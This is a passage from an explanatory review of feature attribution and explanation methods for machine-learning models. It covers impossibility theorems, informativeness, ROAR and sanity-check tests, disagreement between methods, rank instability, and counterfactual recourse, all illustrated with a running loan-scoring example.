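The theorem assumes that the hypotheses concern the model's behaviour in a limited region around the instance, so that some reference cases lie outside it. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either kind of behaviour inside the region with whatever values the proof needs outside it. Neural networks easily meet this second condition, but linear models don't, because a linear function's slope is the same everywhere. For example, if the debt term is a fixed weight times the amount owed, dividing the debt attribution by the difference between Ana's debt and the average debt gives the weight exactly.

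The proof follows the example of the two lenders. It starts with two models, one satisfying each hypothesis near the instance, that give the same prediction for the instance. It then adjusts them far from the instance until, for each feature, their averages over the reference cases agree. The two models now have identical attributions, so any test has the same output probabilities for both. If the test outputs "raise" with probability *p*, it is correct with probability *p* for North and 1 − *p* for South. Including other models in the class can only lower these worst-case probabilities.

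Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem rules out a guarantee about inferences from attribution methods that have both completeness and linearity. Such methods do exist, and Shapley values are an example. Some later papers misstate the result. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), for example, reports that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist".

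*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) is correct that the theorem doesn't apply to its method, which scores the internal parts of a language model. The method only compares the scores with each other, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing it computes. The total is therefore arbitrary, and the method is not complete. It is not linear either, because a part considered alone always keeps its starting score of zero. However, the fact that the theorem doesn't apply is no evidence that inferences from the scores are reliable.

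Several methods from earlier sections also fall outside the theorem. LIME is generally not complete. Conditional SHAP is not linear in the required sense, because it can give debt a nonzero attribution even when the lender looks only at missed payments. The plain gradient is not complete, which helps it describe small changes. At Ana's debt it is 4 for North and −5 for South, which correctly distinguishes the two lenders. But it can mislead for large changes. South's gradient implies that paying off all 5,000 would add 25 points to Ana's score, when it would actually remove 20.

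### Do trained models behave this badly?

A worst-case theorem doesn't establish how often the inference fails. If models like South's were rare, a test with no guarantee could still be right nearly every time. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on ordinary trained networks.

The experiments used a feature's attribution for two tasks. The recourse task was to infer whether increasing or decreasing the feature would move the output in the desired direction. The spurious-feature task was to infer whether the output depended on the feature at all near the instance. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing. Simpler methods, including the plain gradient, did better in some comparisons.

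These inferences failed even for networks that nobody had built to defeat the methods. But the results don't show how often the same inferences fail for the sets of trees that people commonly explain with SHAP, and a reader may be able to answer a different question more reliably from the same attributions.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then testing the model directly. To find out whether more debt would raise Ana's score, the lender can run her application again with a debt of 6,000. This takes one query, and the answer is certainly correct for that amount. KernelSHAP also runs the model on many altered cases, but it condenses the results into one number per feature, and those numbers may not contain the answer.

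Broader questions take more queries. One such question is whether some amount of debt within a certain range would get Ana the loan. If 5 per cent of those amounts would, 60 random queries have about a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If only 0.1 per cent would, the same chance takes about 3,000 queries. Varying several features together is harder still, since ten values for each of six features make a million combinations. Direct querying also requires a precise question, and a person who has just been refused may not have one yet.

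### Informative explanations

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns complete and linear methods and particular questions about a model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) test more kinds of explanation against a weaker standard. They ask whether an explanation lets a reader conclude anything about the model's predictions for other cases that the reader couldn't already conclude from the prediction for the explained case.

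Their definition starts from the class *F* of models that the reader considers possible. Learning that Ana scored 70 narrows *F* to the models that give her 70, which they call F_predict. Learning the explanation narrows it again, to the models that give her both that score and that explanation, which they call F_explain. Now draw a random sample *S* of other cases and list every pattern of predictions that each class could produce for them. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that F_explain can produce fewer patterns:

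Pr( F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S ) > 0.

The loan model with its three yes/no features satisfies this definition. Suppose all Ana knows about the lender is that it has a table of eight scores. After she learns that she scored 70, the applicant with none of the three features could still have any score. If she also learns that her Shapley values relative to that applicant are 10, 20 and 30, she can use completeness to infer that the applicant's score is 10. The explanation is therefore informative. But it doesn't rule out the lender at which removing her missed payment would raise her score, so an informative explanation may still not answer the reader's question. Günther and colleagues accept this and describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

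An explanation can rule out some models and still be uninformative. A decision tree's output is flat except where it jumps from one leaf to another, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. If Ana learns that the gradient is zero at her values, she can rule out trees that jump exactly there. But moving the jump very slightly away from her values gives a tree with the same predictions for any finite sample of other people, so she has learned nothing about how the model treats them.

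Günther and colleagues apply the definition to four kinds of explanation: gradients, interventional SHAP, counterfactual explanations, and anchors, which are rules that cover the instance and mostly lead to the same decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions; all polynomials | functions whose gradient is bounded and changes at a limited rate; polynomials of bounded degree with bounded coefficients |
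| Interventional SHAP | decision trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | trees of any depth; all continuous functions | trees of limited depth; functions that change at a limited rate, if the explanation includes the counterfactual's score |
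| Nearest counterfactual | – | trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

Anchors without exceptions and nearest counterfactuals do better because they give the model's decision for a whole region. If the nearest person who would get a different decision is a certain distance from Ana, everyone closer to her gets the same decision she does. In practice, programs search for counterfactuals with shortcuts that may miss the nearest one.

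The proof for SHAP uses the fact that, when features are continuous, Ana's interventional SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average and its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with her, such as the same income to the cent. A random applicant almost certainly shares none. Any tree that gives Ana her score and SHAP values can therefore be modified to give any scores to any finite list of applicants who share no exact value with her, without changing her explanation. A deep enough tree can put each of these applicants in a tiny leaf containing nobody who shares an exact value with Ana, and assign the chosen score there. A further adjustment elsewhere in the tree restores the overall average.

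This argument fails if the depth is limited. A tree of depth *K* has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so a large enough sample can have points in every leaf. The sample's scores then constrain the average, and the SHAP values can rule out some combinations.

Günther and colleagues prove that the uninformative cases in the table stay uninformative for any finite number of explained instances (for anchors, as long as the rules don't overlap). This is surprising because people often average many SHAP values to understand a model as a whole. But each explanation constrains the model on only a very small part of the space of possible cases, and a rich enough class of models can still do something else wherever the sample falls.

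### What the reader already knows

These negative results use a strict standard, under which a reader may exclude a model only if it is logically incompatible with the explanation, however implausible the model is. By that standard, a million known predictions from an unrestricted class of models would give no information about the next applicant either. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that readers might reasonably exclude models as improbable, and leave a theory of this to future work. Someone who has seen a thousand similar SHAP values and expects the next one to be similar is making an ordinary inductive inference. The theorems don't refute that inference, but they show that its justification has to come from something other than the explanations.

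Generalising from direct queries requires the same kind of justification. Unlike an attribution, though, a query shows what the model does in the case queried, and that may be the only case that matters to Ana, who is deciding whether to pay off part of her debt.

Background knowledge can make an explanation more informative. A developer who has limited a tree to a depth of three knows that the class is small, and SHAP is then informative. Ana doesn't know how the lender built its model, so the same list of numbers may be uninformative for her until somebody tells her about the restriction. More knowledge doesn't always make an explanation more informative, though, since a linear model's gradient adds nothing for someone who already knows the model's weights. The table also gives a reason for restricting a model's complexity, and Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful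 local explanations for all instances only if it is already simple.

The provider can also attach a guarantee to the explanation. Suppose the lender guarantees that, for all applicants within a stated range of Ana's values, none of the three SHAP values differs from hers by more than 2 points. Completeness then implies that these applicants' scores are within 6 points of hers, between 64 and 76, however complicated the model is outside the range. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values with such a guarantee are informative if a random case has a positive probability of falling within the range and the permitted differences are small enough.

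Stable SHAP values still don't show what would happen if one feature changed. For the heart-disease model, Günther and colleagues therefore propose an "explanation card" that covers a region containing the patient's 50 nearest neighbours. For every patient in the region, they vary the age, record how the prediction changes, and draw the largest and smallest changes as two lines around the SHAP values. The doctor can read the plot as the effect of age on the prediction only if the lines are close together.

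There is a mathematical reason to expect the lines to be close in some regions. If, within a region, fixing any one of the *d* features leaves an average variance of at most ε in that feature's SHAP value, then some additive model matches the original there with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. But the lines, which are the most useful part of the card, come from changing the age and running the model again, the kind of direct query that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The card includes SHAP values because people already use them.

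### Exploration without a guarantee

Many people use attributions only to get ideas, and they don't need a guarantee for that. Günther and colleagues agree that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data and finding faults in code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. For example, the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", and a developer didn't need LIME's score to prove this, because they could delete the word from a few messages and see whether the predictions changed.

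This defence works only if somebody does the checking and the attributions are better than chance at picking out what to check. A developer with 279 features and time to vary only ten needs a ranking that picks out influential features more often than a random choice would. This requirement is much weaker than those in the theorems, and the developer can test whether the ranking meets it by also varying ten features chosen at random. Ana gets one explanation of one decision and usually cannot query the model to check it. She may spend a year paying off a debt because of what she thinks the explanation means.

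## How attributions are tested, and how far they agree

Anyone can check an attribution for the loan model against its formula, which fits on one line. A neural network with millions of weights offers no known correct attribution to compare against, so researchers use indirect tests. Each test checks for something a good attribution should do, and a method can pass one test and fail another.

### Deleting the highest-ranked features

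A common test is to delete features in the order of their attributions and see how fast the prediction changes. Ana's Shapley values rank her missed payment first, then her debt, then her income. Deleting them in that order takes her score from 70 to 30, 20 and then 10, while the opposite order takes it to 60, 30 and then 10. The score falls faster in the first order, which counts in favour of the Shapley ranking.

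The test uses only the ranking of the features, so it can't distinguish Shapley values of 10, 20 and 30 from removal scores of 10, 30 and 40. The tester also has to replace each deleted feature with some value, which favours methods that represent missing features the same way.

A more serious problem is that the altered inputs may be unlike anything the model was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using a network that classified photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, with 76.68 per cent accuracy. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, but new networks trained on images altered in this way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information was still there, and the original network had failed mainly because it had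 not been trained on such images. A fall in accuracy after deletion is therefore weak evidence that the deleted pixels were important.

### Deleting and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each setting.
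4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the ranking.

They first tried it on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order. Without retraining, removing features made accuracy fall quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until informative features were removed.

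They then tested 18 versions of attribution methods on three collections of photographs. As controls, they used a random ranking and an edge detector, which finds sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network) did no better than the random ranking and usually did worse. SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions for 15 noisy copies of an image, didn't help. Two variants of it did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the attributions before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

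These results are less damaging to Integrated Gradients than they look, because ROAR measures what a new model can learn from the remaining pixels, and the new model may work differently from the one being explained. Suppose again that a lender uses only missed payments, and that everyone with high debt has missed a payment. A correct attribution ranks the missed payment first. But if the tester deletes it and retrains, the new model will use debt and predict just as well, so the attribution will score badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features, but answer that accuracy should drop sharply once all the copies are gone. Such a drop would show that the copies mattered together, but not which of them the original model used.

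The retrained network can also learn from the positions of the deleted pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that its own ROAR results are imperfect for this reason. The shape of the deleted area matters too. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that smoothing one method's maps was enough to improve its ROAR result to match its best competitors.

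Song, Cha and Seo developed this observation into a systematic criticism in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, with a new version for a 2026 workshop). They blurred attribution maps without looking at the model or the image, so the blurring could not add information about the model. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved 78 of 81 results on ROAD, a later variant of ROAR that tries to remove the clues in the pattern of deletions.

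Scattered deletions probably destroy little information because neighbouring pixels carry similar information. On bird photographs, deleting a random half of the pixels left retrained networks with 71 per cent accuracy, while deleting a random rectangle of the same area left them with 28 per cent. Neither deletion used information about the model. Across the methods that Song and colleagues tested, the smoothness of a map by itself accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in ROAR accuracy. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to delete whole objects, so part of those methods' success may come from the shape of what they delete.

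Song and colleagues also prove that a ranking can do better on ROAR while containing no information about the model. Suppose that missed payments predict default and debt is irrelevant, but a lender's badly trained model relies on debt. A correct attribution for that model ranks debt first, but deleting debt would not make a retrained model less accurate. A procedure that ranked missed payments first for every model would therefore score better. Song and colleagues still consider ROAR usable, but advise against ranking methods by it alone.

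### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) set a much weaker requirement. If an attribution describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In another test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

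Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed the weight test because their maps hardly changed, however much of the network was randomized. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The pattern of positive and negative values lost all correlation with the original almost at once, but the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The outline remains because the method multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and the reference, and with a black reference that difference is the image itself. A person could easily take the map for an explanation of the network's prediction, even though the randomized layers have lost what they learned.

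Failing this test is informative, but passing it shows little. A procedure that used the weights only to generate random noise would pass, because changing the weights would change the noise.

Later work suggests that a method's failure can depend on the images used in the test. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. With one object per image, a method may highlight that object for both a trained network and a random one, so the maps will look alike even if the method is sensitive to the weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the result may depend on how the tester randomises the weights.

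### Planting a shortcut

Testers can check an attribution method by designing the training data so that they know which feature the model will probably rely on. Suppose a tester adds the colour of the application form to the lender's past records, with blue for every borrower who defaulted and another colour for everyone else. A model trained on these records will probably rely on the colour, so a good attribution method should give it most of the credit.

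The tester has to confirm that the model uses the shortcut, which is easy to do by changing the colour on some applications and checking whether the scores change. It also helps to run the attribution method on a model trained without the shortcut. If the colour still gets a high attribution, the result reflects the records rather than the model.

The tests that use images with several objects work on the same principle. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* describes one model that learned to name the shape in an image and another that learned to name the digit. The saliency maps highlighted the shape for the first model and the digit for the second, and both differed visibly from the maps for an untrained network.

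This is the most direct test, but planted shortcuts are usually blatant. A method that finds a single decisive feature may still miss a weak effect spread over thirty correlated features. The expected attribution also has to match what the method is meant to measure. If blue forms and missed payments tend to occur together, conditional Shapley values will divide the credit between them, as intended.

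### Small changes to the input

Other tests are based on the idea that similar inputs should have similar explanations. The tester changes an image slightly without changing the predicted class, then measures how much the attributions change. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that these changes may come from the network's own sensitivity rather than a flaw in the attribution method.

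Suppose a lender's model adds 30 points to the score of anyone who owes more than 5,000. Two applicants who owe 4,990 and 5,010 are almost identical, but a correct attribution to debt is 0 for the first and 30 for the second. The jump is in the model, so a method that smoothed it over would be less faithful.

Kiourti and colleagues count two inputs as similar only if the network also gives them similar scores for the predicted class. They find such inputs by training a generator for each image to produce variations on it. They compared their measure with older measures on handwritten digits, small photographs and chest X-rays, using a well-trained and a badly trained network for each. On the photographs, an older sensitivity measure ranked Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained network but fourth for the badly trained one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both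 networks.

The goal was a consistent order, but consistency doesn't prove that the order is right. Similar scores can also have different causes. In the loan model, an applicant with only a low income and an applicant with only high debt both score 20, but their attributions should have nothing in common. A method can be robust without being faithful. For example, one that gave everybody the same attribution would be perfectly robust. In these experiments, SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but did worst on a deletion-based measure of faithfulness.

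### How often methods disagree

Without a decisive test, many people run several methods and hope that they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attributions at work. Twenty-two said they almost always use more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 said they often run into disagreements. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, and nearly all thought it pointless to compare the attribution values across methods.

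Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The table applies them to two of Ana's earlier attributions. With the all-no applicant as the baseline, her Shapley values for income, debt and the missed payment are 10, 20 and 30. With the applicant who has only high debt as the baseline, they are 10, 0 and 40. The first four measures use the top two features from each attribution.

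| Measure | What it is | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of top features that both lists contain | 1/2 |
| Rank agreement | share that also have the same position | 1/2 |
| Sign agreement | share that both lists contain with the same sign | 1/2 |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same position and sign | 1/2 |
| Rank correlation | 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse | 0.5 |
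| Pairwise rank agreement | share of pairs in the same order | 2/3 |

They applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The data covered 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each, 1,000 German loan applicants with twenty features each, news sentences, and photographs. The models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks.

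For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly reversed order (a negative correlation) for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally worse for the loan applicants and worse again for text, where rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or single pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels.

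Two random choices of five features out of seven have an average feature agreement of 0.71, so a high value for the defendants is weak evidence of real agreement. Rank agreement can understate similarity, because one extra word at the top of a list moves every other word down a place and can reduce the agreement to zero.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the defendants and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 67 per cent of the pairs that included it, and gradients multiplied by the input in 7 per cent. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or its date of publication. About as many were that one explanation matched the participant's intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

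Fourteen participants said they encountered such disagreements in their work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The widely quoted finding that 86 per cent of practitioners resolve disagreements arbitrarily or not at all is therefore based on twelve of these fourteen people.

### Different questions and mistakes

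Ana's two attributions in the table disagree because they compare her with different people, but both are exactly right. Much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found also seems to come from methods measuring different things. Plain gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed well with gradients multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This is to be expected, because the first pair measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in a feature, while the second also takes account of how large the feature's value is. The two pairs give different numbers even for a linear formula, where it is clear what the model does.

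Sampling error probably explains little of the result. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing, and for the defendants they ran KernelSHAP on all 128 coalitions, which makes it exact.

Sampling error can be large in everyday use, but it is easy to detect. If the same method gives different answers on two runs with the same model and settings, the difference is error. So is any difference between two programs that should compute the same quantity, such as KernelSHAP with every coalition and TreeSHAP with the same reference cases. If LIME and Integrated Gradients differ, the user has to work out what each one measures. Sarpong and Commey say that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That is true of methods that work as intended, but a method that ignores the model's weights is wrong.

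*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This may help users, but it changes the model and doesn't show which explanation of the original model was right. Several methods may also make the same error, so their agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is correct.

### Retraining can change the ranking

Rankings can also change when a developer trains the same kind of model on the same data with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. In May 2026, Caraker and colleagues proved that such changes are sometimes unavoidable when features are collinear, meaning their values are so closely related that a model can use one in place of another.

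In the earlier lending example, every applicant has either both high debt and a missed payment or neither. One training run might produce the earlier formula, which ignores debt and adds 50 points for a missed payment. The next might produce a formula that ignores missed payments and adds the 50 points for high debt instead. Both give every actual applicant the same score, but the average size of the interventional Shapley values is 25 for the missed payment and 0 for debt in the first model, and the reverse in the second.

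The theorem concerns global rankings, which order features by their importance to a whole model. It considers three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the first has the larger attribution in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order. (This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the prediction.)

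To prove this, assume that training can produce one model in which missed payments have the larger attribution and another in which debt does. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say missed payments. If the ranking is stable, it also puts missed payments first for the second model, so it is not faithful to that model, where debt has the larger attribution. The same argument applies if the ranking puts debt first, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

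This reasoning assumes that both models can occur. That assumption is reasonable when two features are equally useful and training treats them alike. But if missed payments predict default clearly better than debt does, training may favour missed payments every time, even though the two are correlated. The assumption also fails if the training procedure always produces the same model.

Caraker and colleagues checked the work in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof. The core theorem requires only the assumption about the two models, while the full set of 305 theorems and lemmas also uses 16 axioms. Translating the work into Lean exposed two inconsistencies that informal review had missed. The check establishes that the conclusions follow from the axioms, but it doesn't test whether the axioms describe real models.

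Caraker and colleagues derive a formula for how unevenly boosted trees, which are trained one after another to correct earlier errors, divide attribution between two correlated features. If the correlation is ρ, one feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the other. The derivation assumes, among other things, that a feature's attribution is proportional to how often the trees use it. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives a ratio of 5.3, but the ratios they measured by counting splits in the trees were about 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth. They describe such formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

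They also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable attributions in 68 per cent. The true share is probably higher, because the survey had only a 32 per cent chance of detecting instability at its 10 per cent threshold. But public datasets are not a random sample of the data that lenders or hospitals use.

Their remedy is to train many models, average the attributions, and report a tie when two features can't be separated. In the lender's case, the average over the two models is 12.5 each for debt and the missed payment. On synthetic data, the order of two correlated features differed between single models 16 to 19 per cent of the time, and between averages of 25 models 3 to 4 per cent of the time. (The paper's summary promises less than 1 per cent.) The number of models needed for a 5 per cent rate is about

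M = 2.71 × (σ/Δ)²,

where Δ is the average difference between the two attributions and σ is how much that difference varies from model to model. If σ is twice Δ, 11 models are enough. For the least stable pair in a breast cancer dataset, the formula gives about 120.

Averaging across models helps a researcher who wants to know which features tend to matter in models trained on these data, but Ana needs an explanation of the one model that refused her. If that model uses only missed payments, an average that attributes half the decision to debt describes it wrongly. Each of the unstable rankings correctly described its own model.

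### Misleading attributions and audits

The tests above use ordinary models, but researchers have also deliberately built models whose attributions mislead, such as the discriminatory ones mentioned earlier whose explanations look fair. Sarpong and Commey say it is well documented that manipulation can produce almost any attribution map while changing the prediction negligibly. A method that passes every test on ordinary models may still fail on models built to mislead.

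An auditor therefore can't treat a low attribution for race or postcode as proof that a model ignores it, especially if the lender computed the attribution. When features are collinear, a lender could also train twenty equally accurate models and submit the one in which postcode ranks lowest. The attribution would be correct for that model, and no one would have tampered with it.

Auditors can rely more on direct queries and comparisons between groups than on attributions, provided they choose the cases themselves and test the model the lender actually uses. The two models that swap debt and missed payments have opposite attributions, but they make the same decision about every actual applicant, so comparing refusal rates gives the same result for both.

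## Other explanations of a single prediction: changes, rules, examples and words

An auditor who runs a model on altered cases can offer the results as counterfactual explanations, such as "Without your high debt, you would have got the loan." This avoids having to decide how to divide the 20 points for having both high debt and a missed payment. Counterfactuals and attributions can also differ on which features matter. For example, Ana's low income has a positive Shapley value, but removing it would not reverse the refusal.

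### Finding a small change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treat the search for a counterfactual as an optimisation problem. Many changes would reverse a decision, so they look for one that stays close to the original case. If *x* is the instance, *y*′ the desired score and *d* a measure of distance, the counterfactual *x*′ is the solution to

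min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired score, and the second penalises large changes. In practice, a program finds the best *x*′ for a small λ, then raises λ until the score is close enough to *y*′. The same software that trains a neural network can do this by keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the input.

Suppose the desired score for Ana is 49, just under the threshold, and the distance is the number of features changed. If her record is left alone, the total to minimize is 441λ, because (70 − 49)² is 441. It is 121λ + 1 if her low income is removed, 81λ + 1 if her debt is removed, and 361λ + 1 if the missed payment is removed. Changing two features always gives a higher total than removing the debt alone, so the program recommends removing the debt once λ is above 1/360. But removing the debt gives a lower total than removing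 the missed payment only because the resulting score of 40 is nearer to 49 than a score of 30 is. That difference doesn't matter to Ana, who gets the loan either way. A search for any accepted score would rank both changes equally.

The choice of distance matters even more. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grade average and entrance exam score, then asked what changes would give each student an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the program entered fractions and negative numbers for race, which the data recorded only as 0 or 1. When they restricted race to those two values, the program raised one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, because it counted a one-point change in grade average the same as a one-point change in exam score.

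They therefore suggest adding up the absolute changes, each divided by how much that feature typically varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of feature *k* from its own median. Using absolute changes instead of squares tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanation short. With this distance, the program changed only exam scores and, for the black students, race. The formula doesn't suit Ana's features, though, because the median absolute deviation of a yes/no feature is zero whenever one answer is more common than the other. Someone would have to choose another weight.

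The black students' counterfactuals show that the network's predictions for them depended on race, but the white students' counterfactuals, from the same network, did not change race. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that doesn't change a protected attribute is not evidence that the attribute was irrelevant.

### Changes that a person can make

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, since the smallest change may not be the most useful. Researchers use "recourse" to mean a change that a person could really make to get a different decision, such as Ana reducing her debt.

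Attributions are a poor guide to recourse, the changes a person could make to reverse a decision. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) say in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* that many US lenders write their refusal notices by listing the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. To find out how often such lists help, they trained models on three public credit datasets and checked every permitted change to each refused applicant's features. In one dataset, a logistic regression refused 56 per cent of applicants. Of those refused, 41 per cent could have reversed the decision by changing one feature, 37 per cent needed to change at least two, and 22 per cent could not have reversed it.

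For that model, 77 per cent of the SHAP lists and 93 per cent of the LIME lists contained no feature that would reverse the decision by itself. Even a perfect method would fail for the 59 per cent of applicants who had no such feature. Among the applicants who had one, SHAP listed at least one for about 55 per cent and LIME for about 18 per cent. Removing features that nobody can change, such as age, helped only a little.

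Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by a responsiveness score, which is the share of permitted changes to a feature that reverse the decision. For Ana's refusal, debt scores 1 and income scores 0. The missed payment also scores 0, because it can't be changed. If every feature scores 0, the applicant either has no recourse or has to change several features together, and the lender can check which.

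Even a list of responsive features may not be enough to act on. One applicant in the data was using 99 per cent of the available credit. The model would have approved this person at 66 per cent, rejected them at 55 per cent and approved them again below about 50 per cent. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could get the loan only by earning at least 581 less. If a notice had named "income", this person would have tried to earn more, which would not have helped.

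*RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 methods of searching for recourse, using four datasets and up to 50 unfavourable predictions for each combination of model and data. The methods had different strengths, and none was best overall. On data about criminal defendants, the method of Wachter and colleagues always succeeded for a linear model, changing only one feature, but it succeeded 74 per cent of the time for a neural network. Two methods designed to give more robust advice changed all seven features for the linear model, so their advice would be hard to follow.

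Advice can also stop working when the lender replaces the model. Ahmed and colleagues generated advice for a neural network trained on German credit data, then tested it on a network trained on another version of the data. Between 34 and 100 per cent of the advice still worked, depending on the method. The method that reached 100 per cent found no successful change for the network trained on the defendants' data.

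### Changing the score or changing the risk

A change can reverse a model's decision without affecting the outcome the model is meant to predict. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call a reversed decision "acceptance" and a change in the actual outcome "improvement". They imagine a hospital that uses symptoms to predict which visitors have Covid. An infected visitor who takes cough drops may be let in but is still infected. Vaccination could reduce a visitor's actual risk of infection.

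The lender has the same problem. Suppose its risk scores are accurate and 100 applicants share Ana's profile, with a real default risk of 70 per cent. Another 100 have low income and high debt but no missed payment, and their real risk is 30 per cent. A firm offers to get missed payments deleted from people's records. If half of the first group pay, 150 applicants will have clean records, and their average risk will be 43 per cent. If the whole first group pays, the average for all 200 will be 50 per cent. Once the lender retrains its model on the new records, the lender will refuse everybody, including the 100 applicants who never missed a payment.

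Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, study this cycle mathematically for models that compute a weighted sum. The lender publishes a model, applicants make the changes that gain them the most for the effort, and the lender retrains on the results. They prove that repeated retraining approaches a stable model, one that further retraining leaves unchanged, if changes take enough effort that applicants respond only weakly to each new version. In their experiments on credit data, models that accounted for how changes affect repayment gave applicants less reason to manipulate irrelevant features.

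König and colleagues would change the advice instead. Their method recommends the cheapest action *a* for which

P(good outcome after doing a, given the person's present features) ≥ a chosen level.

They argue that a lender that promises to honour advice that doesn't improve the outcome commits itself to wrong predictions, while a lender that makes no promise may waste applicants' effort. To avoid both problems, the lender would have to know whether paying off debt makes people more likely to repay a new loan, which it can't learn from its model.

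Wachter and colleagues avoid causal assumptions, partly because they also want to help people check their data for mistakes. Ana can't change a past missed payment, but a counterfactual about it is still useful to her, because if the record is wrong, she knows that correcting it would get her the loan. König and colleagues agree that contesting a decision requires an explanation that is true to the model, while recourse requires one that is true to the process the model predicts. A lender that removes every unchangeable feature from its explanations makes them better for recourse but worse for finding errors.

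### Rules that guarantee a decision

A rule can explain a prediction by stating which conditions are enough to keep it the same, whatever else changes, whereas a counterfactual describes a change that would alter it. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced rules of this kind, called anchors, which allow a few exceptions. Unlike LIME, the method doesn't give a number for each feature.

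An anchor's precision is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same decision as the instance, and its coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy the rule. *MAnchors* (2025) defines the task as finding the rule with the greatest coverage among those that have, with high probability, at least a chosen precision. Some possible rules for Ana's refusal are as follows, assuming all eight loan profiles are equally common.

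| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 1/4 | 1 |
| low income | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| high debt | 1/2 | 1/2 |
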